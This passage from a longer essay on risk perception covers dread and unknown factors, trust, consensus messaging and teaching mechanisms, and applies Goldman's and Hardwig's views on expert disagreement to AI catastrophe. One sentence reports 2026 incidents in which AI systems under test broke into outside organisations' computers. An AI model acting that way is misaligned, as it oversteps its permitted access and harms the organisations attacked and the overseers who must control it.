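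Their figures for individual scales come from 95 lay people who rated the thirty hazards. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 with dread and 0.71 with the chance that an accident would be fatal. Its correlation was 0.24 both with how well the people exposed knew the risk and with how well it was known to science. With only thirty hazards, a correlation that small could easily arise by chance. It also seems to be in the opposite direction from the popular claim. If a high score meant "well known", as a high score on the voluntariness scale meant "voluntary", people judged the better-known hazards slightly riskier.

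The 2013 scores show the same pattern more strongly. In the averages Fox-Glassman and Weber published, perceived risk has a correlation of about 0.66 with dread and about −0.64 with how unknown the risk is to the people exposed. Handguns and smoking were rated near the top for risk, and respondents thought the people exposed knew these dangers well. Food colouring was rated the least known and tied for the lowest risk.

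A hazard's score on the unknown scale seems to do very little to raise or lower its perceived risk. People thought the less-known hazards were less likely to kill, and they had been told to judge the risk of dying. Among hazards of equal severity, the link between being unknown and perceived risk shrinks to about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero in a list this short.

A larger map of hazards, which Slovic and colleagues drew from 18 scales, shows the same pattern across more varied examples. Microwave ovens and water chlorination were unknown but not dreaded, while nerve gas was dreaded but known. Hazards that were both unknown and dreaded, such as radioactive waste and DNA technology, best fit the popular picture of fear, but their dread ratings are enough to explain why people thought them so risky.

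Estimates of how often people die from various causes also go against the popular claim. In the 1980 chapter by Slovic and colleagues, people wrongly thought that murder killed more Americans than diabetes or stomach cancer, and about as many as strokes, which in fact killed around eleven times as many. Hardly anyone can explain how stomach cancer develops, while everyone knows how a shooting kills. If dangers seemed greater when their mechanisms were hard to understand, the errors should have gone the other way. The researchers' explanation is that people judge an event to be common when examples come easily to mind, and newspapers report many more murders than strokes. These were estimates of frequency, though, and someone can overestimate how common murder is without worrying about it.

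There are two reasons not to dismiss the unknown factor entirely. First, most of the original thirty hazards were familiar, such as lawnmowers and railways, and by 2013 people thought science understood nearly all of them. Ratings of scientific understanding therefore varied too little to predict much, and a list of new technologies might give a different result. Second, the factor seems to affect what people infer from an accident more than how risky they think a hazard is beforehand.

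Perceived risk has predicted demand for action less consistently than dread has predicted perceived risk. In 1978, people wanted the largest reductions in the hazards they thought riskiest. By 2013, this relationship had almost disappeared. People rated handguns the riskiest hazard, yet on average they thought the current level of risk from handguns was about acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the hazards had become safer since 1978, or that the League members had stricter standards. Knowing how much people dread something therefore helps predict how risky they will say it is, but is less reliable for predicting what they want done.

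### What "unknown" measures

Even a strong effect of the unknown factor would not have proved the popular claim. People use the scales to rate how precisely a risk is known to those exposed or to scientists, not whether they themselves understand how the technology works. A nuclear engineer could say that residents near a reactor know little about its dangers, and someone who has no idea what a reactor does could say that scientists know them exactly.

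One result comes closer to supporting the popular claim. Among the 95 lay people, those who thought that people exposed to nuclear power knew less about its risks tended to judge it riskier (a correlation of −0.24, on the same reading of the scale). They may have felt that somebody was imposing a danger on people who had not been told about it, which is more a complaint about fairness or honesty than a fear of the mysterious. The result was also not typical, since the average correlation of this kind across all thirty hazards was zero.

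### Does averaging create the pattern?

One severe critic of the psychometric work, Sjöberg (2006), argued in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that its conclusions rest on a misleading method that researchers kept reusing. He objected to averaging, which makes the factors seem to explain people's judgements far better than they do.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that half of the variation in each person's ratings reflects an opinion everyone shares, the other half reflects personal taste and carelessness, and the shared opinions on dread and risk have a correlation of 0.7. Within one person's ratings of the thirty hazards, the correlation would be only about 0.35, because the personal variation in both scales weakens it. Averaging over 95 people removes almost all of that variation, and the correlation rises to about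 0.69. The average therefore describes the shared opinion well but overstates how closely dread and risk are related in any one person's ratings.

Slovic and colleagues had noticed the problem twenty years earlier and reanalysed their own data. For each hazard, they tested whether the people who dreaded it more also judged it riskier. The correlation between perceived risk and dread fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.19, and the correlation with severity fell from 0.71 to 0.26. They called this "modest support" for their theory at the level of individuals.

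But *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) points out that the two sets of figures address different questions. The first is why people judge nuclear power riskier than bicycles, and the second is why some people judge nuclear power riskier than others do. Most researchers who stopped averaging also switched from the first question to the second, so the drop can't be attributed to averaging alone. A fairer test would compare how each person rates different hazards.

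Slovic and colleagues also defended their approach by arguing that researchers can't explain disagreement unless people disagree. If everyone dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some people think it riskier than others do, even if dread is the reason they all think it risky. An earlier study had dealt with this problem by seeking out people who would disagree. Its 367 respondents included carwash attendants, nuclear engineers and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and many of the relationships found across hazards also appeared among these respondents.

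Sjöberg's objection is a good reason to distrust large claims about how well the factors explain what any one person thinks. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997) similarly questioned whether qualities such as dread belong to the hazards or vary with the person judging them. Neither objection supports the idea that people fear the unknown as such. The unknown scales correlated only weakly with perceived risk when the researchers averaged people's ratings, and on average not at all when they did not.

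### Judging risk by an overall feeling

People who do not judge a risk by its mechanism need another way to judge it. One proposal is that they use the *affect heuristic*, judging both the risk and the benefit of a thing by a single good or bad feeling about it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, would see it as both dangerous and unnecessary. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites research on several technologies which found that people saw the ones they considered more useful as safer.

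Risk and benefit ratings may be opposed simply because the riskier technologies really do have fewer benefits. To test this, Melissa Finucane and colleagues ran experiments, which they published in 2000. They hurried some participants, expecting people short of time to rely more on feeling, and found that risk and benefit ratings became more strongly opposed. They also gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. People who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risk. Learning about a reactor's benefits can apparently reduce someone's fear of it, even if they learn nothing about how reactors fail.

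Neither the 1978 study nor the 2013 repeat found a clear relationship between perceived risk and benefit across the thirty hazards. This is weaker evidence against the affect heuristic than it seems, because different people rated the risks and the benefits, so no single person's feeling could shape both ratings. People may also differ in how they judge. In a study described by Slovic and colleagues, one type of respondent saw beneficial activities as safe and useless ones as risky, as the affect heuristic predicts, while another thought the most useful activities were also the most dangerous. An average over both types would show very little relationship.

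### Where AI might fall

Researchers who study opinion on AI often cite the psychometric tradition, but recent studies have tended to use it for other purposes. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares how the public and academic AI experts rate AI's risks, benefits and overall value. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also focuses on how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses a national Pew Research Center survey to group American adults by how they see AI, then examines how worried each group is about driving safety. These studies can show who is worried and what they weigh against the worry. To place AI on the dread and unknown factors, a researcher would have to ask people to rate it on the older scales alongside reactors, X-rays and bicycles.

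Until somebody does, any position for AI is a guess. Loss of control would probably score high on both factors, near DNA technology and radioactive waste, because it is new, experts disagree about it, and an AI system that nobody can correct is uncontrollable by definition. A program that recommends films would presumably fall near microwave ovens, which few people understand or fear. "AI" as a single item could fall anywhere between the two, depending on what respondents had in mind, so it would be better to list its uses separately. Slovic's group did this with nuclear power, splitting it into uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents, and the two factors hardly changed.

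If AI follows the older pattern, people will judge its risk mainly by how catastrophic and uncontrollable they think it is, and very little by how mysterious they find it. Comparing the film recommender with an AI system that controls weapons would test this. If people rated the recommender nearly as risky as the weapons system only because they could explain neither, that would be stronger evidence for the popular claim than any so far.

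## Relying on other people's word

Almost no one who fears a reactor accident has seen one. People believe it would be a catastrophe because others have told them so, and they learn about most new, rare or invisible dangers the same way. They can do this without knowing how the dangers work, but they need some way to decide whom to believe.

### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He concludes that a layperson can rationally believe something if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. A patient who knows nothing about hearts may still have good evidence that her cardiologist understands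 them. Hardwig thinks she can rationally believe the cardiologist even if she could never learn to do the cardiologist's work and would not understand an explanation of it.

His main argument is that requiring people to hold the evidence themselves in order to be rational leads to an absurd result. As a society learns more, each member can check a smaller share of what it knows, so people's beliefs would become less rational. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would also end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred to experts.

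Scientists also rely on each other, as Keil observed of researchers who use brain scanners. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. If knowing something requires having all the evidence for it, none of the 99 authors knows what they discovered.

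But Hardwig allows two exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. When even the best experts disagree, the layperson has no method for deciding between them and must either suspend belief or choose one for reasons that are not rational. Both exceptions seem to apply to AI catastrophe.

### Choosing between experts on AI

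In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who did most to develop modern AI, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and is as eminent as Hinton and Bengio, has called such fears preposterous.

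Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a novice in this position is less helpless than Hardwig suggests. A novice who can't assess either expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking one expert's are better. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, how many other experts agree with each of them, and what other experts think of each one's competence.

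Novices can seldom judge the arguments directly, because only specialists can check many of the claims. They may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman takes as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. A novice may also need some expertise to tell whether a reply meets an objection or changes the subject. In June 2023 Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The audience's vote moved by only a few percentage points, towards the sceptics, so the debate can't have made it obvious which side knew more.

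Counting experts is easier, but the count means little unless they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with probability theory. Let H be the claim that AI poses a grave danger, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. A novice who learns this should multiply the odds on H by

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

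where P stands for probability. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that X has an 80% chance of believing H if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The first bracket is then 4, and a novice who started at even odds should now think H 80% likely. If Y is equally accurate and worked separately, the second bracket is also 4, and the probability rises to 94%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, the second bracket is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. It also stays there if Y agrees with X only some of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

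AI researchers read the same papers and often share teachers and employers, so hundreds of signatures on a statement are much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent opinions. The same is true of the sceptics. Hinton's signature may count for more than most, because he had long thought that machines smarter than people were decades away and said in 2023 that he had changed his mind. Goldman still gives weight to people who agree with someone after checking their reasons for flaws. But when experts are more evenly split, as AI researchers are in surveys, he thinks novices often have no good reason to side with the larger group, since the smaller one may be more reliable or more independent.

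Qualifications do not separate the two sides. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for the same line of work. Winning it shows that they are good at building AI, which is different from being good at foreseeing how AI will affect the world. Goldman distinguishes between experts who know the answers to a field's main questions and those who know only the evidence and what others make of it. There may be many experts on AI catastrophe, but only of the second kind.

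Experts' interests are hard to judge. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Drug companies profit from playing down the dangers of their products, so an AI company head who warns that his product could kill everyone seems to be speaking against his own interest. Critics reply that the warning advertises the product, since anything that could end civilisation must be powerful, and that strict safety rules would hurt smaller rivals most. People who dismiss the danger can have interests too. LeCun worked for a company with an obvious reason to oppose restrictions. Researchers who study AI safety need funders to take the danger seriously, and Goldman notes that whole fields may exaggerate their evidence to win funding.

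If a company head would give the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, his bracket in the calculation is 1, and his warning should leave the novice's opinion unchanged. People who conclude that AI must be safe because its makers are hyping it overcorrect for this bias. Novices can give more weight to people who have less to gain, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers.

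Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something that other people don't. The record in AI is mixed. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. LeCun said in 2022 that no amount of text would teach a machine that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly.

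Neither prediction was about loss of control, and nobody can build a record of correctly predicting a catastrophe that would happen only once. But people who warn of one can build a record on smaller predictions, which others can check against events such as the 2026 incidents in which AI systems under test broke into outside organisations' computers.

A novice could reasonably remain unsure who is right, but can follow Hardwig's advice to suspend belief and still be concerned. If one gas engineer says that a boiler is leaking carbon monoxide and another, equally qualified, says that it isn't, a sensible householder turns it off and opens a window. For a harm as bad as extinction, a probability far below 50% is enough to justify concern. To put the matter aside, the novice would need reason to think the sceptics much more credible than the warners, and the evidence above doesn't provide one.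 The novice does need grounds for thinking that the warners are competent, because otherwise the same reasoning would justify concern about any prediction of disaster. Goldman's criteria are better at providing those grounds than at showing which side is right.

### Whether trust matters more to people who feel ignorant

Philosophers ask whom people should trust, while psychologists have studied whether people who feel ignorant about a hazard depend more on *social trust*, the willingness to rely on those who manage a technology or warn about it.

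Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 participants to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, how much they trusted the authorities managing each one, and how much they knew about it. Trust was strongly correlated with perceived risk and benefit for hazards that people felt they knew little about. The more they trusted the authorities, the smaller the risk and the larger the benefit they saw. The correlation was not significant for hazards they felt they knew well.

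The result is appealing because it suggests that people who know little about a hazard substitute trust for knowledge, judging the people in charge instead of the hazard itself. If so, trust should matter a great deal for AI, but less as people learn more. Risk researchers came to treat the study as foundational, but later tests gave mixed results, and most covered only one hazard each.

Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study on a much larger scale. They added eight hazards to the original 25 and registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose it after seeing the results. Of the 1,256 people who finished the questionnaire, they excluded 186 for failing attention checks or answering too fast. The remaining 1,070 were 446 paid online participants in the United States and 624 university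 students in Germany and the Netherlands. Each person rated all 33 hazards, for a total of 35,310 sets of ratings. The analysis compared each person's ratings of different hazards, which avoids the averaging that Sjöberg objected to in the older psychometric work.

People saw less risk in hazards whose regulators they trusted more, but the relationship was weak. When their trust was one standard deviation higher, perceived risk was 0.16 standard deviations lower. The relationship also varied a lot from hazard to hazard.

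The new data did not support the central finding of the 2000 study, which implied that the relationship should be strong where people feel ignorant and disappear where they feel informed. The relationship was −0.15 where self-rated knowledge was low and −0.18 where it was high. Trust therefore mattered very slightly more to people who felt informed, a difference that was statistically reliable but too small to matter in practice. For perceived benefits, self-rated knowledge made no reliable difference. The pattern for risk was the same when the researchers used only the original 25 hazards, used the original statistical method, or allowed for age, sex, education and politics.

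They suggest that the original result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that the relationship may have changed since 2000, as the internet gave people other places to look things up. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, but either way there is now little reason to expect people to stop relying on trust once they feel informed. People also saw slightly more risk in the hazards they felt they knew more about (0.09), which is further evidence against the idea that feeling ignorant makes a danger more frightening.

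Pauer and colleagues then found that personal control might explain when trust matters. They asked people how much control they felt they had over each hazard, from much less than they would like to much more. The link between trust and perceived risk was slightly stronger where people felt they had less control than they wanted (−0.13) than where they did not (−0.10). The gap was wider for hazards that people often met in daily life (−0.27 against −0.20) and absent for those they seldom met. The researchers interpret this to mean that people who can't protect themselves have to depend on a powerful person or body, so their sense of the danger depends more on how much they trust that person or body.

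This is plausible, but the researchers treat it as exploratory because they had not specified the analysis in advance. The effects are also small and correlational, and they measured each quality with a single question.

AI was not one of the 33 hazards. The closest to loss of control over AI was probably an asteroid impact, which people had hardly any experience of and felt unable to control. It was among the hazards that showed the original pattern, in which trust mattered more to people who felt they knew little. But with 33 hazards, some would show that pattern by chance, so the asteroid result is weak evidence about how people form opinions on AI.

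### Trusting managers and trusting warners

In these studies, people with more trust generally perceived less risk because the questions were about trust in those who manage a hazard. Someone who trusts the nuclear regulator can expect it to keep reactors safe. Trust in those who warn about a hazard should have the opposite effect, since someone who trusts climate scientists has more reason to believe the climate is in danger. Pauer and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, trust can go with greater perceived risk for some hazards. When a health agency both announces an epidemic and runs the vaccination programme, people who trust it can become more certain that the disease is dangerous and also more confident that they will escape it.

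AI companies are in a similar position, since they manage the technology and their leaders also warn about it. A person who distrusts them might worry more, believing that careless people control something dangerous, or worry less, dismissing the warnings as marketing. Researchers therefore can't tell how worried people are by asking whether they trust AI companies.

Most Americans have little or no confidence in the government or companies to handle AI well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. When asked about their confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, 67% answered "not too much" or "none", and 59% answered the same about US companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in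 the government, and 8% in the companies. When Pew asked the same questions in August 2024, 62% lacked confidence in the government and 59% in the companies.

The changes within each party were much larger. The share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government's regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61% between the two surveys, while among Democrats it rose by 20 percentage points to 74%. Democrats are now also more likely than Republicans to distrust the companies (65% against 53%), although the parties hardly differed on this in 2024. The obvious explanation for the change in views of the government is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the surveys. Changes in what people knew about AI are unlikely to have moved the two parties in opposite directions.

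If trust in those managing a hazard is related to concern about AI as it is for other hazards, people who lack this confidence should be somewhat more concerned. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, which is consistent with this, but the two majorities may not be the same people. The questions about confidence also covered only those managing AI. To learn how much Americans rely on people who warn about AI, pollsters would have to ask about independent researchers separately from companies.

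### Telling people what scientists agree on

A message such as "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change" gives people only scientists' word for the claim, so experiments with such messages can test whether that is enough to change their beliefs.

The theory behind these messages is the *gateway belief model*, which van der Linden and colleagues tested in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Many people underestimate how much scientists agree. Correcting this mistake should make them more convinced that climate change is real and more worried about it, which should in turn increase their support for action. According to *The gateway (mis)belief model*, researchers generally assume that people use a mental shortcut, taking agreement among scientists as a sign that the scientists are right. On Goldman's account, this shortcut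 is reasonable as long as the scientists check and criticise each other's work instead of copying each other's conclusions.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recent test, with 10,527 participants. Some read a message that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and others read a version adding that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The standard message brought people's estimates of the consensus closer to the truth by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial effect for a short text. It only slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, and had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding the statement about a crisis made no further difference.

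People readily accepted the correction about what scientists think, but it changed their own views much less. This could be because many of them already believed in climate change, or because they don't simply adopt scientists' opinions as their own. Većkalov and colleagues also found that the messages worked better on people who had underestimated the consensus more, and so had more to correct. These included people on the political right and people with less trust in climate scientists. This suggests that a consensus message need not divide people further along political lines. The participants were online volunteers rather than representative samples, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for whole populations.

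People's estimates of a consensus can also fall. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes earlier experiments in which people thought scientists agreed less after reading claims by sceptical organisations or news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space, or after watching a video that presented climate change as a conspiracy. According to the 2015 gateway study, even a little apparent disagreement among scientists can weaken public support for action.

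Anyone who wants to do the same for AI faces a serious obstacle, because experts have no consensus on AI catastrophe to report. A news report can fairly give Hinton and LeCun equal time, whereas pairing a climate scientist with a lobbyist creates false balance. Anyone describing expert opinion honestly would have to say that many leading researchers think the danger is grave and many others don't. Hearing this might raise concern among people who assume that only cranks worry about AI, and lower it among people who assume that all the experts are worried. The climate experiments don't show which effect would be larger, because they tested messages that reported near-unanimity.

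Campaigners could look for narrower claims that more experts agree on. The 2023 statement, for example, was that the risk deserves priority, and it gave no probability. This let hundreds of people sign it without agreeing on one, but it also means readers can't learn from the statement how worried to be.

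## When explaining the mechanism changes minds or behaviour

The consensus messages that Većkalov and colleagues tested gave people the scientists' conclusion without the reasons for it. A teacher can instead explain how a danger works, so that people can follow the steps themselves. Researchers have tried this with climate change, colds and the Covid-19 pandemic, and measured what people then believed or did.

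### Four hundred words on the greenhouse effect

Ranney and Clark (2016), in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, first checked how many people could already explain global warming. They questioned 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego, and only 12% mentioned gases that trap heat. Nobody gave the central step, which is that sunlight reaches the ground largely as visible light and the ground gives the energy off again as infrared, a kind of light people can't see. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared, so the energy takes longer to escape into space. Adding more of these gases slows its escape further, and the Earth warms up.

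Even so, 80% of those questioned accepted that the planet was warming, and 77% that human activity was a significant cause. Most of them agreed with scientists while knowing almost none of the physics. Those who could explain more of it were somewhat more likely to agree (a correlation of 0.22), but the correlation doesn't show whether the understanding or the agreement came first.

To settle that doubt, the researchers wrote a 400-word, two-minute explanation of the mechanism and asked people the same questions before and after they read it. Among 80 psychology students at the University of California, Berkeley, the average score for explaining the mechanism rose from 3.8 to 6.5 out of 9 and was still 6.3 about four days later. Acceptance of global warming rose much less, from 6.20 to 6.54 on a scale from 1 to 9, and then fell to 6.44. Among 38 adults recruited online, the average mechanism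 score rose from 1.9 to 4.8 and acceptance from 6.3 to 6.6. The 28 who came back five or six days later had forgotten some of the physics, but their acceptance had held.

The longest follow-up was at a high school in Northern California, where 63 chemistry students had three 15-minute lessons in one week. Three days later, their answers about how they intended to treat the environment had risen from 5.7 to 6.2 on a nine-point scale. After 34 days, only about 0.2 points of that gain remained. Half of the students also guessed six climate statistics and then learned the true values. After 34 days, these students remembered roughly twice as much of the mechanism as the other half, who had guessed figures unrelated to climate.

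These gains are small, and the study design makes them less certain. Everybody learned the mechanism, so there was no untaught comparison group, and people who answer the same questions twice may guess how the researchers hope their answers will change. Ranney and Clark tried to rule this out by skipping the first round of questions for some of the university students, and they considered the check successful. The four-day gain in acceptance at Berkeley is also reliable only by a one-sided test, which checks for a rise but not a fall.

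People evidently don't need to learn the mechanism to change their minds, because facts that explain nothing can also persuade them. Ranney and Clark asked another 38 people online to guess seven climate statistics, including one about how far scientists agree, and then showed them the true figures. Their acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8 without their learning anything about infrared light. This was a slightly larger rise than in a similar group given the explanation, but Ranney and Clark did not compare the two methods in one experiment, so nobody can say which works better.

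Misleading statistics moved people the other way. Groups that want to play down global warming publicise figures such as a cooling of 0.2°F between 1940 and 1975, which is accurate but hides more than a century of warming. Berkeley students' acceptance of global warming fell from 6.5 to 6.2 after they saw two such figures, and other students who saw eight ended up at 5.9. Ranney and Clark expect that knowing the mechanism would protect people from these figures, because they could ask how extra greenhouse gases could fail to warm the planet, and the people quoting the figures have no rival mechanism to offer. This is plausible, and it would be the best reason for teaching physics instead of facts. To test it, researchers would have to show the misleading figures to people who had already read the explanation.

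The explanation changed conservatives' views about as much as liberals'. In the online group that read it, the correlation between conservatism and change in acceptance was −0.03, and of the eight most conservative people, five became more accepting and one slightly less. Ranney and Clark present this as evidence against "stasis theory", their term for the view that culture shapes opinion so strongly that teaching people climate science is largely futile. They count Kahan among its defenders. A group of 38 is too small to rule out a moderate difference between liberals and conservatives, though the experiments with statistics gave the same result. The two positions may also conflict less than they seem to, since Kahan and colleagues tested knowledge of general science and, judging by the San Diego results, hardly any of their participants could have explained global warming.

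### Rules and reasons in Hong Kong classrooms

After the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe and often fatal lung infection, the psychologist Terry Au sent her team into Hong Kong schools to see how pupils were protecting themselves. *Do You Understand?* (HKU Bulletin, 2006) reports that the children wore masks all day but took them off for physical education. They contaminated their hands by handling the dirty masks, then threw a ball to one another. Teachers had told them to wash their hands frequently, without saying whether that meant three times a day or once a minute.

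Au designed a course called Think Biology to replace the usual list of dos and don'ts. Children imagined the flu virus as something alive in the classroom and learned that it can survive outside the body for several hours, that it gets in through the eyes, nose and mouth, and that disinfectant or hot water kills it. Au described an early version of the study in a 2005 conference paper, *Folkbiology Meets Microbiology*. One fourth-grade class, chosen at random, took the course and another learned the list. In *Folkbiology meets microbiology*, Au, Chan and colleagues (2008) extended the work to third-graders and added a modified replication.

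The researchers showed the children video clips and asked them to spot risky behaviour. Those who had learned the biology spotted more of it and were better at explaining why it was risky. The researchers also asked each child individually to handle some food. After the biology course, more children cleaned their hands first without being told to. The children who had learned the list were no more likely to do so than before, even though hand washing was on the list.

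This is better evidence than a change on a rating scale because it shows what the children did. An obvious weakness of the early version is that the two classes it compared also had different groups of friends and perhaps different teachers. The repeat makes a fluke less likely, but a test of clean hands at school doesn't show whether children catch fewer colds at home.

Teaching the biology seems to help because it covers situations the list leaves out. No list is likely to mention taking off a mask to play ball, but a child who pictures a live virus on the mask can work out the risk. Zamora, Romo and Au (2006), in *Using biology to teach adolescents about STD transmission and self-protective behaviors*, found something similar with American seventh-graders. One group spent three days learning how HIV, chlamydia and gonorrhoea spread, while a control group spent the same time memorising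 the same information. The first group knew more biology and answered questions about risky behaviour with more certainty. Students who reasoned more biologically were also better at identifying the risks of less familiar infections, though the study did not measure their behaviour.

Knowing more does not always lead to safer behaviour. American children aged four to seven who were tested after the Covid-19 pandemic began knew more about how illness spreads, and reasoned about it better, than children tested just before, but they were no better at avoiding infection. Their parents had mostly talked to them about risks and precautions and said little about how germs get from one person to another, so the children may have learned the risks and precautions without understanding the biology behind them.

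The Hong Kong pupils already accepted that flu was real, so their lessons are mainly evidence about whether understanding helps people who are already concerned do the right thing, rather than whether it makes people concerned. The pupils needed only three or four facts about where a virus lives and how it gets into the body, which is far less than a full explanation of flu.

### What people get wrong about doubling

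In the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the danger was still small where people lived, and to judge it they mainly needed to understand how fast it would grow. While each infected person infects more than one other, an epidemic grows by multiplication, and the total number of cases doubles at roughly regular intervals. If the doubling time is d days, N cases become N × 2^(t/d) after t days. *Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate this kind of growth, often by assuming the same number of cases is added in each period.

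The United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March 2020 and about 50,000 three days later. Someone who sees that the number has doubled will forecast very different totals from someone who sees that it has grown by 25,000.

| Date | Doubling every three days | Adding 25,000 every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 28 March | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 31 March | 200,000 | 100,000 |
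| 3 April | 400,000 | 125,000 |
| 6 April | 800,000 | 150,000 |
| 9 April | 1,600,000 | 175,000 |

By 9 April the first forecast is nine times the second, though on 28 March they were only 25,000 cases apart. The mistake also hides what a precaution can achieve. If people kept their distance and the doubling time stretched from three days to five, the total on 9 April would be 400,000 instead of 1.6 million. The real count that day was roughly 460,000, because growth had slowed once most Americans were under orders to stay at home and because a shortage of tests kept the count down. The 1.6 million figure was a poor prediction, but it estimated what would happen if nothing changed, which is what people need to know when they decide whether to support a restriction.

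In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) studied Americans online in the second half of March 2020. They first asked people to recall the number of cases on each of the past five days. People overestimated the numbers for the earlier days and underestimated them for the later ones, and on average they underestimated the growth by 46%. Conservatives made this mistake more than liberals.

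In the second study, some participants read three sentences warning them that many people forget how the virus speeds up, and that cases were doubling every three days. They described the growth more accurately than those who had not read the warning, and were more supportive of social distancing. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. Half of them first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final forecasts were 173% higher on average than those of people who forecast only day 15, and they also supported distancing more. Since both groups had the same facts, the change came from working through what those facts implied.

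The article reports that the differences in support were statistically significant but doesn't give their size in points on a scale. Participants also answered straight away, so the studies don't show how long the effect lasted. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) reanalysed the American data in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* and found that about 10 to 15% of respondents seemed to have answered carelessly. Careless answers in a forecasting task tend to be far too high, which distorts the average.

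They repeated the third study with 124 German political science students in November 2020, using the American figures in the table above. These students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months, yet they made the same mistake. Those who got help with the doubling gave forecasts 142% higher. They were also more in favour of limits on social contact, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate difference. But the help made no reliable difference to support for closing restaurants, compulsory masks or teaching partly online. Because the study tested four measures, a modest effect on one supports the American result less strongly than if that measure had been the only one tested, although a larger sample might have detected smaller effects on the other three.

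People also supported social distancing without understanding exponential growth. *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing* reports a survey of young Germans in which 39% strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth. Yet in two of three stories about people who broke the distancing rules, more than 80% called the behaviour unacceptable. Correcting the bias may add some support, but most of the support must have had other causes.

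### Asking people to explain

Researchers have also asked people to explain how something works, without teaching them, to see what happens when they find that they can't. The idea comes from Rozenblit and Keil's experiments with zips and can openers, in which people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. In their 2002 paper, *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, they called this overestimate of one's own understanding the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They suspected that people confuse what they could work out by looking at a device with what they remember about it. People also know what the parts are for, and mistake this for knowing how the parts work. Most people never notice the error because they are hardly ever asked to explain fully how something like a zip works.

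Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether strong political opinions depend on the same illusion. Americans gave their views on policies such as a flat tax, sanctions on Iran and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and rated how well they understood each one. They then explained, step by step, how some of the policies would work. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower, and their opinions were more moderate. People who instead listed reasons for their opinions did not become more moderate. In a further experiment, people who explained a policy were less willing to donate a small bonus to a group campaigning on it.

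If this were generally true, trying to raise concern by getting people to think about mechanisms could backfire. A person worried about something they can't explain might try to explain it, fail, and become less sure that it matters.

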